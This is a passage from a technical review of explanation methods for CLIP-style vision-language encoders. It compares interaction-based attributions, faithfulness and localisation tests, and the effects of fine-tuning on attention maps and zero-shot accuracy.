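Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, also hide patches and words, but they fit a richer formula. Their method, FIxLIP, borrows from the theory of cooperative games, which studies how to divide a group's result among its members. The players are the patches and text tokens, and the result for a group M is CLIP's matching score, ν(M), when only that group is visible. FIxLIP approximates it as

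$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

The formula has a constant, a term for each player, and a term for each pair of players, including pairs of patches and pairs of words. FIxLIP chooses the terms that minimize the squared error over random groups in which each player is visible with probability p.

The best-fitting pair terms are weighted Banzhaf interactions. Each one is an average over random groups S of the other players:

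$$e_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_S\big[\nu(S\cup\{i,j\})-\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S\cup\{j\})+\nu(S)\big]$$

Suppose, for one such group, the score is 0.30 with both a frisbee patch and the word "frisbee" visible, 0.24 with only the patch, 0.25 with only the word and 0.23 with neither. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.24 − 0.25 + 0.23 = 0.04. The patch adds 0.05 when the word is visible and 0.01 when it isn't.

Moeller and colleagues start from this same four-term difference. They apply it once, to the whole image and whole caption, and use gradients to divide the result. FIxLIP applies it to each pair separately, in many contexts where parts of the input are hidden.

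The probability p determines which contexts get the most weight. At 0.5 every group has equal weight, and at 0.7 most of the input usually stays visible, so the images and captions look more natural. Baniecki and colleagues found that p = 0.7 better predicted the effect of removing up to half the input, while p = 0.3 was better for removing more, so the right table depends partly on the size of the change being explained.

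Because the image and text encoders are separate and FIxLIP hides patches and words independently, it can encode each masked image and each masked caption once, then score every combination. About 1,450 of each would give the roughly two million scores that Baniecki and colleagues used. Reusing the encodings made the scoring more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

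The number of terms is a bigger obstacle. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, there are 25,425 pairs. One shortcut is to keep only the 72 patches and tokens with the strongest individual effects, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This could discard a patch whose positive and negative pairs cancel out, which a second-order method should reveal. Another shortcut is to keep only the 5,880 pairs that combine a patch with a text token.

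To compare methods, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet pictures into one grid and wrote captions that named one to four of the objects. They counted an interaction as correct if it was positive between a word and its own picture or negative between a word and another picture, and scored each method by the correct share of its total interaction strength. A random table scores 0.25.

| Method, on CLIP ViT-B/32 | One object named | Four objects named |
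|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

First-order methods can't score well with four objects because they give every word the same map, and only a quarter of that map can be right for any one word. Their low scores confirm that matching words to regions requires a table, but the maps could still be right about the caption as a whole.

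Moeller and colleagues' method did best with four objects but did poorly in a test that removed patches and words together in order of importance. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the poor result to the terms the method leaves out, which are those for single patches or words and for pairs within the image or within the caption. The missing single terms are closely related to the assumption about blank inputs, because if a patch changes the score even when every word is hidden, an image with a blank caption doesn't always score zero.

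FIxLIP's table can also show which word in the caption made an image patch important. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar". A map for the whole caption could have highlighted that patch, but it wouldn't have shown that "doll" was the reason.

### Grouping word pieces into phrases

CLIP's tokens don't always correspond to words, which is a particular problem for medical captions. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) applies FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a model trained on scientific images and text. BiomedCLIP can split "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". FIxLIP would then spread the term's importance over four fragments and test captions in which "sad" is visible but "dle" is not.

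The ParseFIxLIP extension uses grammar software to group tokens into phrases and treats each phrase as one player, so all its tokens appear or disappear together. In a caption that mentioned "the right kidney", treating the words separately failed to distinguish the two kidneys, but treating them as one phrase identified the correct one.

Grouping tokens into phrases also reduces the number of terms to estimate. For captions of more than 30 words, it cut the number of players from over 70 to fewer than 15. Phrases gave a much better fit than raw tokens on a measure that penalizes extra terms, and a comparable fit without the penalty. In tests that removed or added the most important players, phrases scored 0.79 and raw tokens 0.73 on short captions, a small difference given how much the results varied between images. On long captions, raw tokens did slightly better.

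Rymarski and colleagues suggest the last result occurs because raw tokens track BiomedCLIP's scattered attention to adverbs and background noise, which grouping deliberately removes. But if the score depends on those things, a faithful explanation should include them, so grouping tokens into phrases can hide some of what the model does even as it makes the table easier to read.

The grammar software also makes mistakes, such as separating "breast" from "nodule" in one caption. In the same set of examples, an arrow drawn on the scan mattered more for the match with "nodule" than the nodule itself. When the researchers turned another scan upside down, its score fell from 0.46 to 0.31 and printed numbers became the main contributors. These are individual cases, but they suggest that BiomedCLIP sometimes relies on marks people have added to an image.

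### Turning an ordinary map into a table

The 2026 paper by Baniecki and colleagues on meta-attributions measures how much each word contributes to a patch's value on an existing first-order map. Its method hides different combinations of words, makes a new map for each combination, and computes each word's Shapley value, the fair share mentioned earlier with hidden clusters.

Suppose a Grad-ECLIP map gives a frisbee patch a value of 0.5 when "dog" and "frisbee" are both visible, 0.4 with only "frisbee", 0.1 with only "dog" and 0 with neither. Adding "frisbee" raises the value by 0.4 whether or not "dog" is visible, so its share is 0.4. "Dog" adds 0.1 in both cases, so its share is 0.1. The shares add up to the patch's original value of 0.5. If the map has nonzero values when all words are hidden, those values form a separate term that isn't assigned to any word.

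The result measures a word's influence on a patch's importance. The patch's influence on the word's importance would be a different number, which Baniecki and colleagues leave for others to investigate. The same approach can measure the joint effect of two words, such as "black" and "dog", on the map.

On the four-picture test with CLIP ViT-B/16, meta-attributions raised the score for four named objects from 0.25 to 0.84 with Grad-ECLIP, 0.90 with GAME and 0.89 with MaskCLIP. Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.86 and FIxLIP scored 0.79, and both took much longer. The exact calculation needs 128 maps for a seven-word caption, which would take about two seconds at the speed Zhao and colleagues measured for Grad-ECLIP.

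However, meta-attributions divide up the values on a map rather than the matching score. A table from MaskCLIP still leaves out the attention weights, and one from Grad-ECLIP still describes a model whose last layer has one attention head instead of twelve. Hiding words shows which of them produced a bright patch on the map, but not whether CLIP's score depended on that patch.

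## How can a map be tested?

Nobody knows the correct map for a given photograph and caption, so researchers test maps indirectly. They remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how much worse the model does, compare the map with objects that people have marked, or check whether the map helps people predict what the model will do. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

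### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test removes pixels in order of their value on the map, highest first, and measures the model's performance after each step. With a faithful map, performance should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so performance should rise quickly. Zhao and colleagues average the accuracy over N steps:

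$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{Acc}^{(n)}_{\text{del}},\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{Acc}^{(n)}_{\text{ins}}$$

$$\text{IMD}=\text{Insertion}-\text{Deletion}$$

A better map has a lower deletion score, a higher insertion score and a higher IMD (insertion minus deletion). Each test changes 0.5% of the pixels per step for 100 steps (N = 100), so it stops when half the image has changed. On ImageNet, CLIP compares each altered photograph with all 1,000 category names, and the accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct name scores highest. A deletion score of 0.25 means accuracy averaged 25% over the 100 steps.

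A useless map that orders pixels at random would probably have an IMD below zero. Because the deletion test uses images with at least half their pixels intact and the insertion test uses images with at most half, CLIP should recognize more of the deletion images whatever the order. If both tests continued to the end with the same filler for missing pixels, a random order would average about zero.

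Accuracy is also an imperfect test because the map explains a matching score, while accuracy depends on which label scores highest. A patch of fur might raise the scores for "husky" and "malamute" equally. Removing it would lower the husky score but could leave the husky's lead unchanged. Moeller and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the matching score itself as they remove patches, and they include a random removal order for comparison. For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, the area under the deletion curve was 16.3 with their method and 20.5 with the random order.

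Both tests depend only on the order of the pixels, so squaring every positive value on a map would change its appearance but not its result. Baniecki and colleagues also test the sizes of the values. They use an explanation to predict CLIP's score for randomly masked inputs and measure the squared error. FIxLIP chooses its values to minimize this error, so it has an advantage in this test.

### Comparing the map with marked objects

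Localisation tests need photographs in which people have outlined the named object. The pointing game counts how often the map's highest point lies inside the outline. With H for the map, G for the set of pixels inside the outline and K for the number of photographs,

$$\text{PG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_i H^{(k)}_i\in G^{(k)}\big]$$

The energy version measures how much of the map's total value lies inside the outline. Mask overlap compares the outline with B, the set of pixels whose value exceeds a chosen threshold:

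$$\text{Energy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}H_i}{\sum_i H_i},\qquad \text{Overlap}=\frac{|B\cap G|}{|B\cup G|}$$

Suppose a dog fills 40 of the 196 patches. One map highlights 12 patches, all on the dog. It passes the pointing game and has an energy of 1, but its overlap is 12/40 = 0.30. Another map highlights the whole dog and 30 patches of lawn, with its highest value on the lawn. It fails the pointing game, although its overlap is 40/70 = 0.57. A uniform map would have an energy of 40/196, or 0.20, so a given energy score is less impressive when the object is larger.

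### Results for ViT-B/16

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-B/16, with Agarwal and colleagues' results for CCI in the last row. The first three columns of numbers are for ImageNet. The COCO column gives the IMD for finding the right image for a caption, and the last two columns come from 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Agarwal and colleagues don't report an IMD, so the values for CCI are the differences between their insertion and deletion scores.

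| Method | Deletion | Insertion | IMD | IMD, COCO | Pointing game | Mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | −0.046 | 0.122 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | −0.069 | 0.185 | 0.125 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | −0.017 | 0.471 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.404 | 0.248 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | −0.037 | 0.576 | 0.347 |
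| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.033 | 0.264 | 0.147 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.890 | 0.287 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.237 | 0.116 | – | – |

CCI did best on both datasets and Grad-ECLIP came second. The ImageNet scores use maps for the correct category, which a user often doesn't know. With maps for the category CLIP predicted, CCI's IMD falls to 0.210 and Grad-ECLIP's to 0.113, but they remain the top two.

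The order of the other methods depends on the dataset. CLIP Surgery came third on ImageNet, where the text is a category name, but fell behind MaskCLIP, GAME and M2IB on COCO, where the text is a full sentence. Zhao and colleagues report that most of Grad-ECLIP's leads are statistically significant, but their test treats the steps of a curve as independent observations. Neighbouring steps share nearly all their pixels, so the p-values are probably too small. The larger gaps on ImageNet are still very unlikely to be due to chance, given the 50,000 photographs used.

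CCI's lead may partly reflect how the methods were tested. Agarwal and colleagues' scores for the older methods match Zhao and colleagues' to about three decimals, which suggests that they reused those scores rather than rerunning the tests. Agarwal and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with random noise, so if Zhao and colleagues used a different replacement, that difference could explain part of the gap. CCI also builds its map by hiding regions and measuring the drop in score, which is close to what the deletion test does. This gives CCI an advantage, though a fair one if the aim is to predict what happens when a region disappears.

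CCI's result also casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' explanation for CLIP Surgery's weak deletion score. They suggest that CLIP Surgery gives the whole object nearly the same high value, so the test doesn't remove the most important pixels first. But CCI gives every patch in a region exactly the same value and has the best deletion score. High values outside the object may be a bigger problem for CLIP Surgery.

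*Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a deletion score of 0.235 on ImageNet for its method, MMEL, which falls between the scores for Grad-ECLIP and CCI. Like Zhao and colleagues, it also tests maps over words by deleting or inserting the five highest-ranked words of a COCO caption. MMEL's deletion score for finding the right image was 0.0992 and Grad-ECLIP's was 0.0996, a difference too small to matter. M2IB did far worse on words, with an insertion score of 0.005 against Grad-ECLIP's 0.129.

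### When localisation and faithfulness conflict

Grad-ECLIP's highest point was on the object in 89.0% of photographs, compared with 57.6% for CLIP Surgery. Its energy was also higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.40. But CLIP Surgery had better mask overlap, at 0.347 compared with 0.287, because it tends to cover the entire object. Grad-ECLIP's maps are more like the map of 12 patches on the dog. Someone who wants to cut the object out of the picture might prefer CLIP Surgery.

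None of these scores measures faithfulness, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Suppose a model recognizes boats entirely by the water around them. A faithful map will have its highest values on the water, so it will fail the pointing game and have little energy or overlap on the boat. A map that outlines the boat will get excellent localisation scores but won't show the model's mistake. The first map should do better on the deletion test, because removing the water destroys the match.

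Localisation scores depend on the model as well as on the map. Moeller and colleagues used the same method on two ViT-B/16 models, one from OpenAI and one from OpenCLIP, trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. On COCO, the map's highest point was in the correct box 79.0% of the time for OpenAI's model and 63.3% for the OpenCLIP model. The OpenCLIP model may rely more on context, or the method may describe it less accurately. The pointing game can't show which explanation is correct.

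Grad-ECLIP may also score high partly because it uses a single attention head. This keeps the map on the named object, but the map then explains an altered model.

### Do unnatural images spoil the deletion test?

Halfway through Agarwal and colleagues' deletion test, a quarter of the image is random noise. Part of the drop in score may only reflect how strange the altered image looks, as with maps made by hiding regions. Hooker and others raised this objection to deletion tests in 2019, and Moeller and colleagues cite it.

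The shape of a map can also affect its score. A solid block of noise can hide a dog completely, while the same amount of noise scattered over the picture may leave the dog recognizable. Two maps that identify the same important areas could therefore get different scores because one is smooth and the other speckled. The insertion test has a similar problem, since a few scattered pixels on a blank canvas are unlike anything in CLIP's training data. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which explains generative vision-language models, starts from a blurred image instead. This looks more natural, but the blurred image already shows the rough layout of the scene.

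One remedy is to train the model on the altered images, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested M2IB. This makes the images familiar, but the retrained model may learn to use new clues in what remains, so the test no longer measures the original model. Baniecki and colleagues' measure can instead give more weight to mostly intact inputs, which reduces the problem of unfamiliarity without removing it.

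Moeller and colleagues' hard negative captions avoid this problem almost entirely, but they only test whether an attribution responds to a wrong word and can't check the ranking of every patch. Deletion is still useful for comparing two maps of similar texture, since both undergo the same treatment, but the absolute scores are harder to interpret.

### Do the maps help people?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether Grad-ECLIP helps people predict CLIP's behaviour. They showed 34 participants pictures with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Participants judged five pictures without maps and then five with a map for each caption. The researchers varied which pictures appeared in which half, so differences in difficulty shouldn't explain the result. Average accuracy rose from 67.6% without maps to 80.0% with them.

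This test is sensible because it concerns the model rather than the location of an object, but the evidence is weak. The improvement is about 0.6 more correct answers out of five. Zhao and colleagues report p = 0.032 from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.066, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

Participants also always judged the pictures with maps second. By then, they had judged five pictures and seen two sets of examples with CLIP's real scores, so practice could account for some of the gain. A control group that saw no maps in either half would have shown how much. The study also didn't test maps from any other method, so it can't show that Grad-ECLIP is more helpful than GAME, for instance.

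Shankar and colleagues (August 2026) used a different kind of test, comparing CLIP's attributions with human gaze. They recruited no new participants and instead compared the attributions with the general pattern that Altmann and Kamide published in 1999. "Eat the" drew CLIP's attributions to the cake more strongly than "move the" did. Across the four models, this advantage fell from 0.267 before the noun to 0.033 once the caption reached "cake". People similarly look at the cake after hearing its name, whichever verb came before.

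The decline in the advantage was clear when Shankar and colleagues analysed all four models together, but only one model showed a statistically significant decline on its own. For "The chef will slice", their best model failed to pick out the fish at any point in the sentence. A version that compared the sentence with the objects' names, using only the text encoder, showed no significant effect of the verb, so the picture seems to contribute something. But the model may simply have learned to associate "eat" with cakes, and Shankar and colleagues note that the original human experiment can't rule out this explanation either.

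A map that resembles human gaze is not necessarily faithful. *GLIMPSE* points out that a comparison with human attention can penalize a map for showing valid clues that people don't use. If CLIP recognizes a kitchen by its floor tiles, a faithful map should show the tiles even if people look at the stove.

### What attributions can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of attribution methods can fail to reveal how a model behaves. Methods in this family meet two conditions. Completeness means that the attributions φ add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input x and its average output for baseline inputs, such as a black image:

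$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here μ is the distribution of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

An example with a single feature shows the difficulty. The feature's baseline is 0 and its real value is 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while a second model's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. Yet increasing the feature slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, so a user can't tell from the attribution which will happen.

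Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a class of models as flexible as neural networks, no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output changes near the real input. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect it.

The theorem is about the worst case, since it requires a rule to work for every model in the class. It doesn't prove that maps of CLIP are usually wrong, though Bilodeau and colleagues also found poor average performance in experiments on eight datasets. The theorem also concerns changes that don't go all the way to the baseline, so it is less relevant to removing a region completely.

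Among methods for CLIP, the theorem is most relevant to Moeller and colleagues' method, which extends integrated gradients to pairs of inputs. They cite the theorem and advise caution in predicting what would happen if an individual feature changed. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-ECLIP and GAME, because their values don't add up to the score. This doesn't show that they are more reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. To learn whether CLIP's score depends on the frisbee, for example, a researcher could edit it out of the photograph in several ways and compare the scores. This is less convenient than a single map but measures the effect directly.

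*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions. Even one group of correlated features can make accurate attributions to single features impossible, while attributions to whole groups can still be accurate. This gives some theoretical support to methods that treat a region or phrase as a unit, such as CCI and ParseFIxLIP, although they still have to choose the right groups.

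### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a test that replaces a model's learned weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and then makes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned, and may only be tracing edges in the photograph. The test doesn't require deleting pixels or marking objects.

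This check doesn't seem to be standard for CLIP maps, and published results are hard to find. Cui and Fan object on similar grounds that Grad-ECLIP gives identical maps for CLIP and its altered version, but they didn't randomize any weights.

Passing the check would be weak evidence anyway. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. With modified tasks, two older gradient methods passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either. A raw attention map ignores the caption completely, but it would probably pass too, because random queries and keys produce different attention weights. For CLIP, changing the caption is an equally simple check. If an image's maps for "dog" and "red car" look the same, at least one of them doesn't explain why the image matches that caption.

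### Do the methods work on newer encoders?

Most of these tests use CLIP ViT-B/16 from 2021. Baniecki and colleagues, in their work on meta-attributions, also tested methods on MetaCLIP 2, a much larger CLIP model, and on SigLIP 2. They used the grid of four pictures described earlier, in which a random explanation scores 0.25.

When the text named one object, GAME scored 0.77 and Grad-ECLIP 0.71 on CLIP ViT-B/16. GAME also led on the ViT-H/14 version of MetaCLIP 2, with 0.84 against 0.76. Grad-ECLIP scored higher in the same test on ViT-B/32, which cuts the image into larger patches, and it was far ahead on ViT-B/16 in Zhao and colleagues' pointing game. Its advantage in localisation therefore depends on both the test and the model.

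MaskCLIP's maps were uninterpretable on the two-billion-parameter version of MetaCLIP 2, so Baniecki and colleagues left them out of their results. MaskCLIP assumes that a patch's value vector in the last layer still describes that patch. They suspect, plausibly, that after 32 layers the vector contains too much information from other patches for this to hold.

SigLIP 2 requires changes to the methods because it has no class token to represent the image. Baniecki and colleagues' version of GAME takes the map from the attention weights in the final pooling step. Their version of MaskCLIP passes each patch through that step separately, as if that patch received all the attention, and compares the result with the text vector. For Grad-ECLIP, they average the gradients and the queries over all patches.

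The adapted MaskCLIP scored 0.89 on the ViT-L/16 version of SigLIP 2 with one object named, while the original MaskCLIP had scored only 0.30 on CLIP ViT-B/16. SigLIP 2's extra training for localisation may have helped, but the adapted MaskCLIP scored only 0.53 on the smaller ViT-B/32 version, where the adapted Grad-ECLIP scored 0.68.

Methods that only hide inputs need fewer changes. With four objects named, FIxLIP scored between 0.75 and 0.88 on all four models. Moeller and colleagues' gradient method scored 0.86 on both CLIP and MetaCLIP 2 but only 0.48 and 0.46 on the two SigLIP 2 models. Agarwal and colleagues describe CCI as independent of the model, although it has to group and block patches inside the encoder. They support this with example maps from CLIP ViT-B/32 and a SigLIP model, without deletion or insertion scores.

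A method that works on one model can fail on another with the same architecture. Shankar and colleagues tried a fifth CLIP model, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on different data from the one they kept. Its attributions to the target object were already negative at the verb, so they excluded it. They suspect a fault in that model or in their software, but haven't yet investigated which.

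## How does fine-tuning change the maps?

The effect of fine-tuning on CLIP's maps depends partly on whether the model trains on captions or on class labels. After training on captions, researchers have checked whether the map for a word falls on the right object, but after training on class labels, they have mostly measured how widely attention spreads over the image. Measuring the spread doesn't require images with marked objects, but it doesn't show whether attention falls on the right object.

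### Training on captions

Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned six CLIP models on COCO and, separately, on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. They trained each model for five epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 64 pairs. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. They used the ordinary contrastive loss, so the training included no information about where objects were.

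They computed attributions between words and image patches before and after tuning, using about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k. They looked at objects named in the caption that appeared only once in the picture and were larger than one patch. For each object, they measured how much of the word's positive attribution fell inside the object's box, and whether the point of highest attribution was inside it. The table gives the COCO results in percent and labels the models by their developer or original training data.

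| Model | Median share in box, before | After | Highest point in box, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonPool | 43.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| DataComp | 38.5 | 72.4 | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| DFN | 46.5 | 71.4 | 54.3 | 74.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 44.2 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 77.1 |

Fine-tuning improved every model. The median share rose most for the DataComp model, which had started lowest, and least for OpenAI's, which had started highest. On Flickr30k, the median share rose from 38.2% to 54.6% for the LAION model and from 64.4% to 73.4% for OpenAI's. Penalties for mismatched words and objects became only slightly more common.

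Moeller and colleagues conclude that the original models don't generalize well beyond the data they were first trained on. This is plausible, since COCO's captions describe what is in the picture, while text from the web often doesn't. But they tested each tuned model on new photographs from the same dataset they had tuned it on, so a model tuned on COCO may not have improved as much on other kinds of pictures.

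The scores also measure localisation, so they don't establish that the maps became more faithful. Some evidence suggests that the tuned LAION model's maps reflect its matching score. When the researchers removed patches in order of attribution, the area under the score curve was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for a random order. However, they tested this only after tuning.

### Differences between objects

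The average share of attribution inside the box varies widely between kinds of object. In the LAION model before tuning, it was 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. It was also high for bears and elephants, and low for cell phones and baseball bats.

Object size probably explains part of this difference, since even a uniform map scores higher when the box is larger. But size can't explain the changes after tuning, because the photographs and boxes stayed the same. Most classes improved, and the largest gains relative to the variation within each class were for horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks. In one example, the word "surfboard" had a negative attribution to the surfboard before tuning, but the tuned model clearly identified it.

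Zhao and colleagues made Grad-ECLIP maps of a chest X-ray and its description, using OpenAI's CLIP and a version fine-tuned on MS-CXR, a dataset of X-rays with text. The original model's map covered the whole lobe of the lung, and the most important words were "defined" and "lobe". The fine-tuned model's map highlighted the abnormal area, and the important words were "defined opacities largely". They explain that the fine-tuned model had learned to match X-rays with descriptions of where the illness is.

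That explanation fits Moeller and colleagues' results, but this is a single example. Grad-ECLIP also changes the last layer of the image encoder before it makes the map. The comparison would be more convincing if hiding the abnormal area had lowered the fine-tuned model's matching score more than the original's.

### Measuring the spread of attention

When researchers train CLIP on class labels, they often attach a new classifier to the image encoder and leave the text encoder out of the training. Xia studied this kind of fine-tuning in April 2026, using CLIP ViT-B/32, which divides an image into 49 patches. The two datasets were EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten types of land, and Oxford-IIIT Pets, which has photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog.

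Xia compared full fine-tuning of the image encoder with LoRA at rank 8, which adapted the query and value matrices. Both methods were run on two datasets with the same four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and five random seeds, for a total of 80 runs. Xia measured attention on a fixed set of 200 images from each dataset.

The main measure was attention entropy. If aⱼ is the class token's attention weight on patch j, and the weights on the 49 patches add up to one, the entropy is

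$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{49}a_j\log a_j$$

Entropy is zero when one patch gets all the attention. With natural logarithms, it is 2.30 when ten patches share the attention equally and 3.89 when all 49 do. Xia averaged the entropy over heads and layers and reported the change as a percentage of the pretrained model's value.

The second measure was the effective receptive field, the smallest fraction of patches that together receive 95% of the attention. If ten of the 49 patches share all the attention equally, it is 10/49, or 0.20. If all 49 share it equally, it is 47/49, or 0.96.

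To see how much of CLIP's general ability survived, Xia also measured its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Zero-shot means the model classifies images without training on that dataset, by comparing each image with short captions such as "a photo of a" plus the category name. Before fine-tuning, CLIP got 60.22% right.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The table gives the averages over 20 runs for each dataset and method.

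| Dataset and method | Change in entropy | Change in effective receptive field | Accuracy on the task | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, full | −0.47% | −1.97% | 98.96% | 11.28% |
| EuroSAT, LoRA | +1.18% | +1.55% | 96.59% | 45.13% |
| Pets, full | −2.32% | −5.18% | 88.94% | 8.54% |
| Pets, LoRA | −0.33% | −1.44% | 70.76% | 58.01% |

On EuroSAT, the effect of full fine-tuning changed direction with the learning rate, which is not visible in the averages over learning rates. Full fine-tuning broadened attention by 1.83% at the lowest rate and narrowed it by 3.99% at the highest, while LoRA broadened it at every rate. On Pets, full fine-tuning narrowed attention at every rate, by at most 3.63%, and LoRA never narrowed it by more than 0.75%.

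Most of the narrowing occurred in the late layers. At the highest learning rate on Pets, entropy in layer 12, the last layer, fell by 20.29% with full fine-tuning and by 11.53% with LoRA. For example, an entropy of 3 is equivalent to attention spread equally over about 20 patches, and a 20.29% fall would reduce it to 2.39, or about 11 patches. Raw attention maps usually come from the last layer, so they may look much more concentrated after fine-tuning even if attention in the rest of the encoder has barely changed.

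LoRA also kept much more of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100, but its average on Pets is misleading. At the lowest learning rate, it reached only 19.13% accuracy on the pet breeds, so it preserved the original model partly by learning very little. In a fairer comparison, LoRA at the highest learning rate reached 91.91% accuracy on the breeds and 51.91% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning at its best setting reached 91.20% on the breeds but only 5.01% on CIFAR-100.

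The same learning rate can change the model by different amounts under the two methods, because LoRA trains far fewer parameters. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the new task is more informative, and in that comparison LoRA still kept more of the original ability.

The loss of zero-shot accuracy also affects how to interpret a caption-specific map. Training on the breeds adjusts the image vectors to suit the new classifier, without keeping them close to the text vectors of matching captions. If the fine-tuned model no longer matches most pictures with the right captions, a strange map for "a photo of a dog" may accurately reflect a matching score that has become unreliable.

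### Does narrower attention mean more forgetting?

In the April study, runs that kept broader attention also tended to keep more zero-shot accuracy. The correlation between the change in entropy and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.61 for EuroSAT and 0.90 for Pets. The correlations with accuracy on the new task were weaker, at −0.14 and −0.43.

Xia warns that this doesn't mean broader attention causes better transfer. A higher learning rate changes the whole encoder more, so it could narrow attention and damage the match with captions even if neither effect caused the other. Whether attention narrowed or broadened also depended on the model. In a separate comparison on EuroSAT, full fine-tuning lowered entropy by 0.14% in ViT-B/32 but raised it by 3.57% in ViT-B/16.

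Xia's follow-up, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), gives more reason for caution. It covers 48 new runs on the same two datasets, with shorter training and three seeds. Within a single dataset and method, the change in entropy still correlated strongly with the share of zero-shot accuracy that survived, with an average absolute correlation of 0.86. But broader attention went with more forgetting in some groups and less in others, and the correlation across all runs was only 0.36.

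On EuroSAT, for example, full fine-tuning raised entropy by 0.99% and LoRA raised it by 0.98% at the learning rates with the best validation accuracy. Yet the fully fine-tuned model kept 41.2% of its original CIFAR-100 accuracy, while the LoRA model kept 86.4%. The fully fine-tuned model lost less on photographs of food, keeping 83.6% of its accuracy.

A better predictor was CKA (centered kernel alignment), which measures how similar the class token's vectors are before and after fine-tuning. It is 1 if they haven't changed. CKA's correlation with the surviving accuracy was 0.96, and the correlation was almost as high when Xia measured CKA after the first of six epochs. CKA compares the token that produces the image vector, so it is more directly related to the matching score than attention weights are.

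In the follow-up, layers 7 to 12 determined whether attention broadened or narrowed in all 48 runs, and in 36 more with ViT-B/16. Xia suggests that the direction depends on where the useful evidence is. Land types have textures that cover the whole satellite image, while the evidence for a pet's breed is all in one animal.

To test this idea, Xia predicted before running two further datasets that attention would broaden for photographs of textures and narrow for traffic signs. In the late layers, it broadened in seven of eight settings for textures and in none of eight for signs, as predicted. This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results, but it still comes from only four datasets. The difference between satellite images and pets was also less clear on ViT-B/16, where attention broadened in five of six settings for EuroSAT and three of six for Pets.

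### Spread doesn't show which object gets the attention

Entropy depends on the sizes of the attention weights but not on where they fall. Suppose the class token gives weights of 0.5 to a dog patch, 0.3 to a frisbee patch and 0.2 to a lawn patch. After fine-tuning, it gives 0.2 to the dog, 0.5 to the frisbee and 0.3 to the lawn. The frisbee now gets the most weight instead of the dog, but the entropy is still 1.03 and the effective receptive field is also unchanged.

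A fall in entropy could therefore mean that attention has moved to the dog's face, to the frisbee or to a single patch of sky. In one of Xia's examples, full fine-tuning concentrated nearly all the last layer's attention on one patch of a picture of a traffic sign. We could not tell from entropy alone whether that patch was part of the sign. Broader attention is just as ambiguous, since it could cover more of the dog or more of the background.

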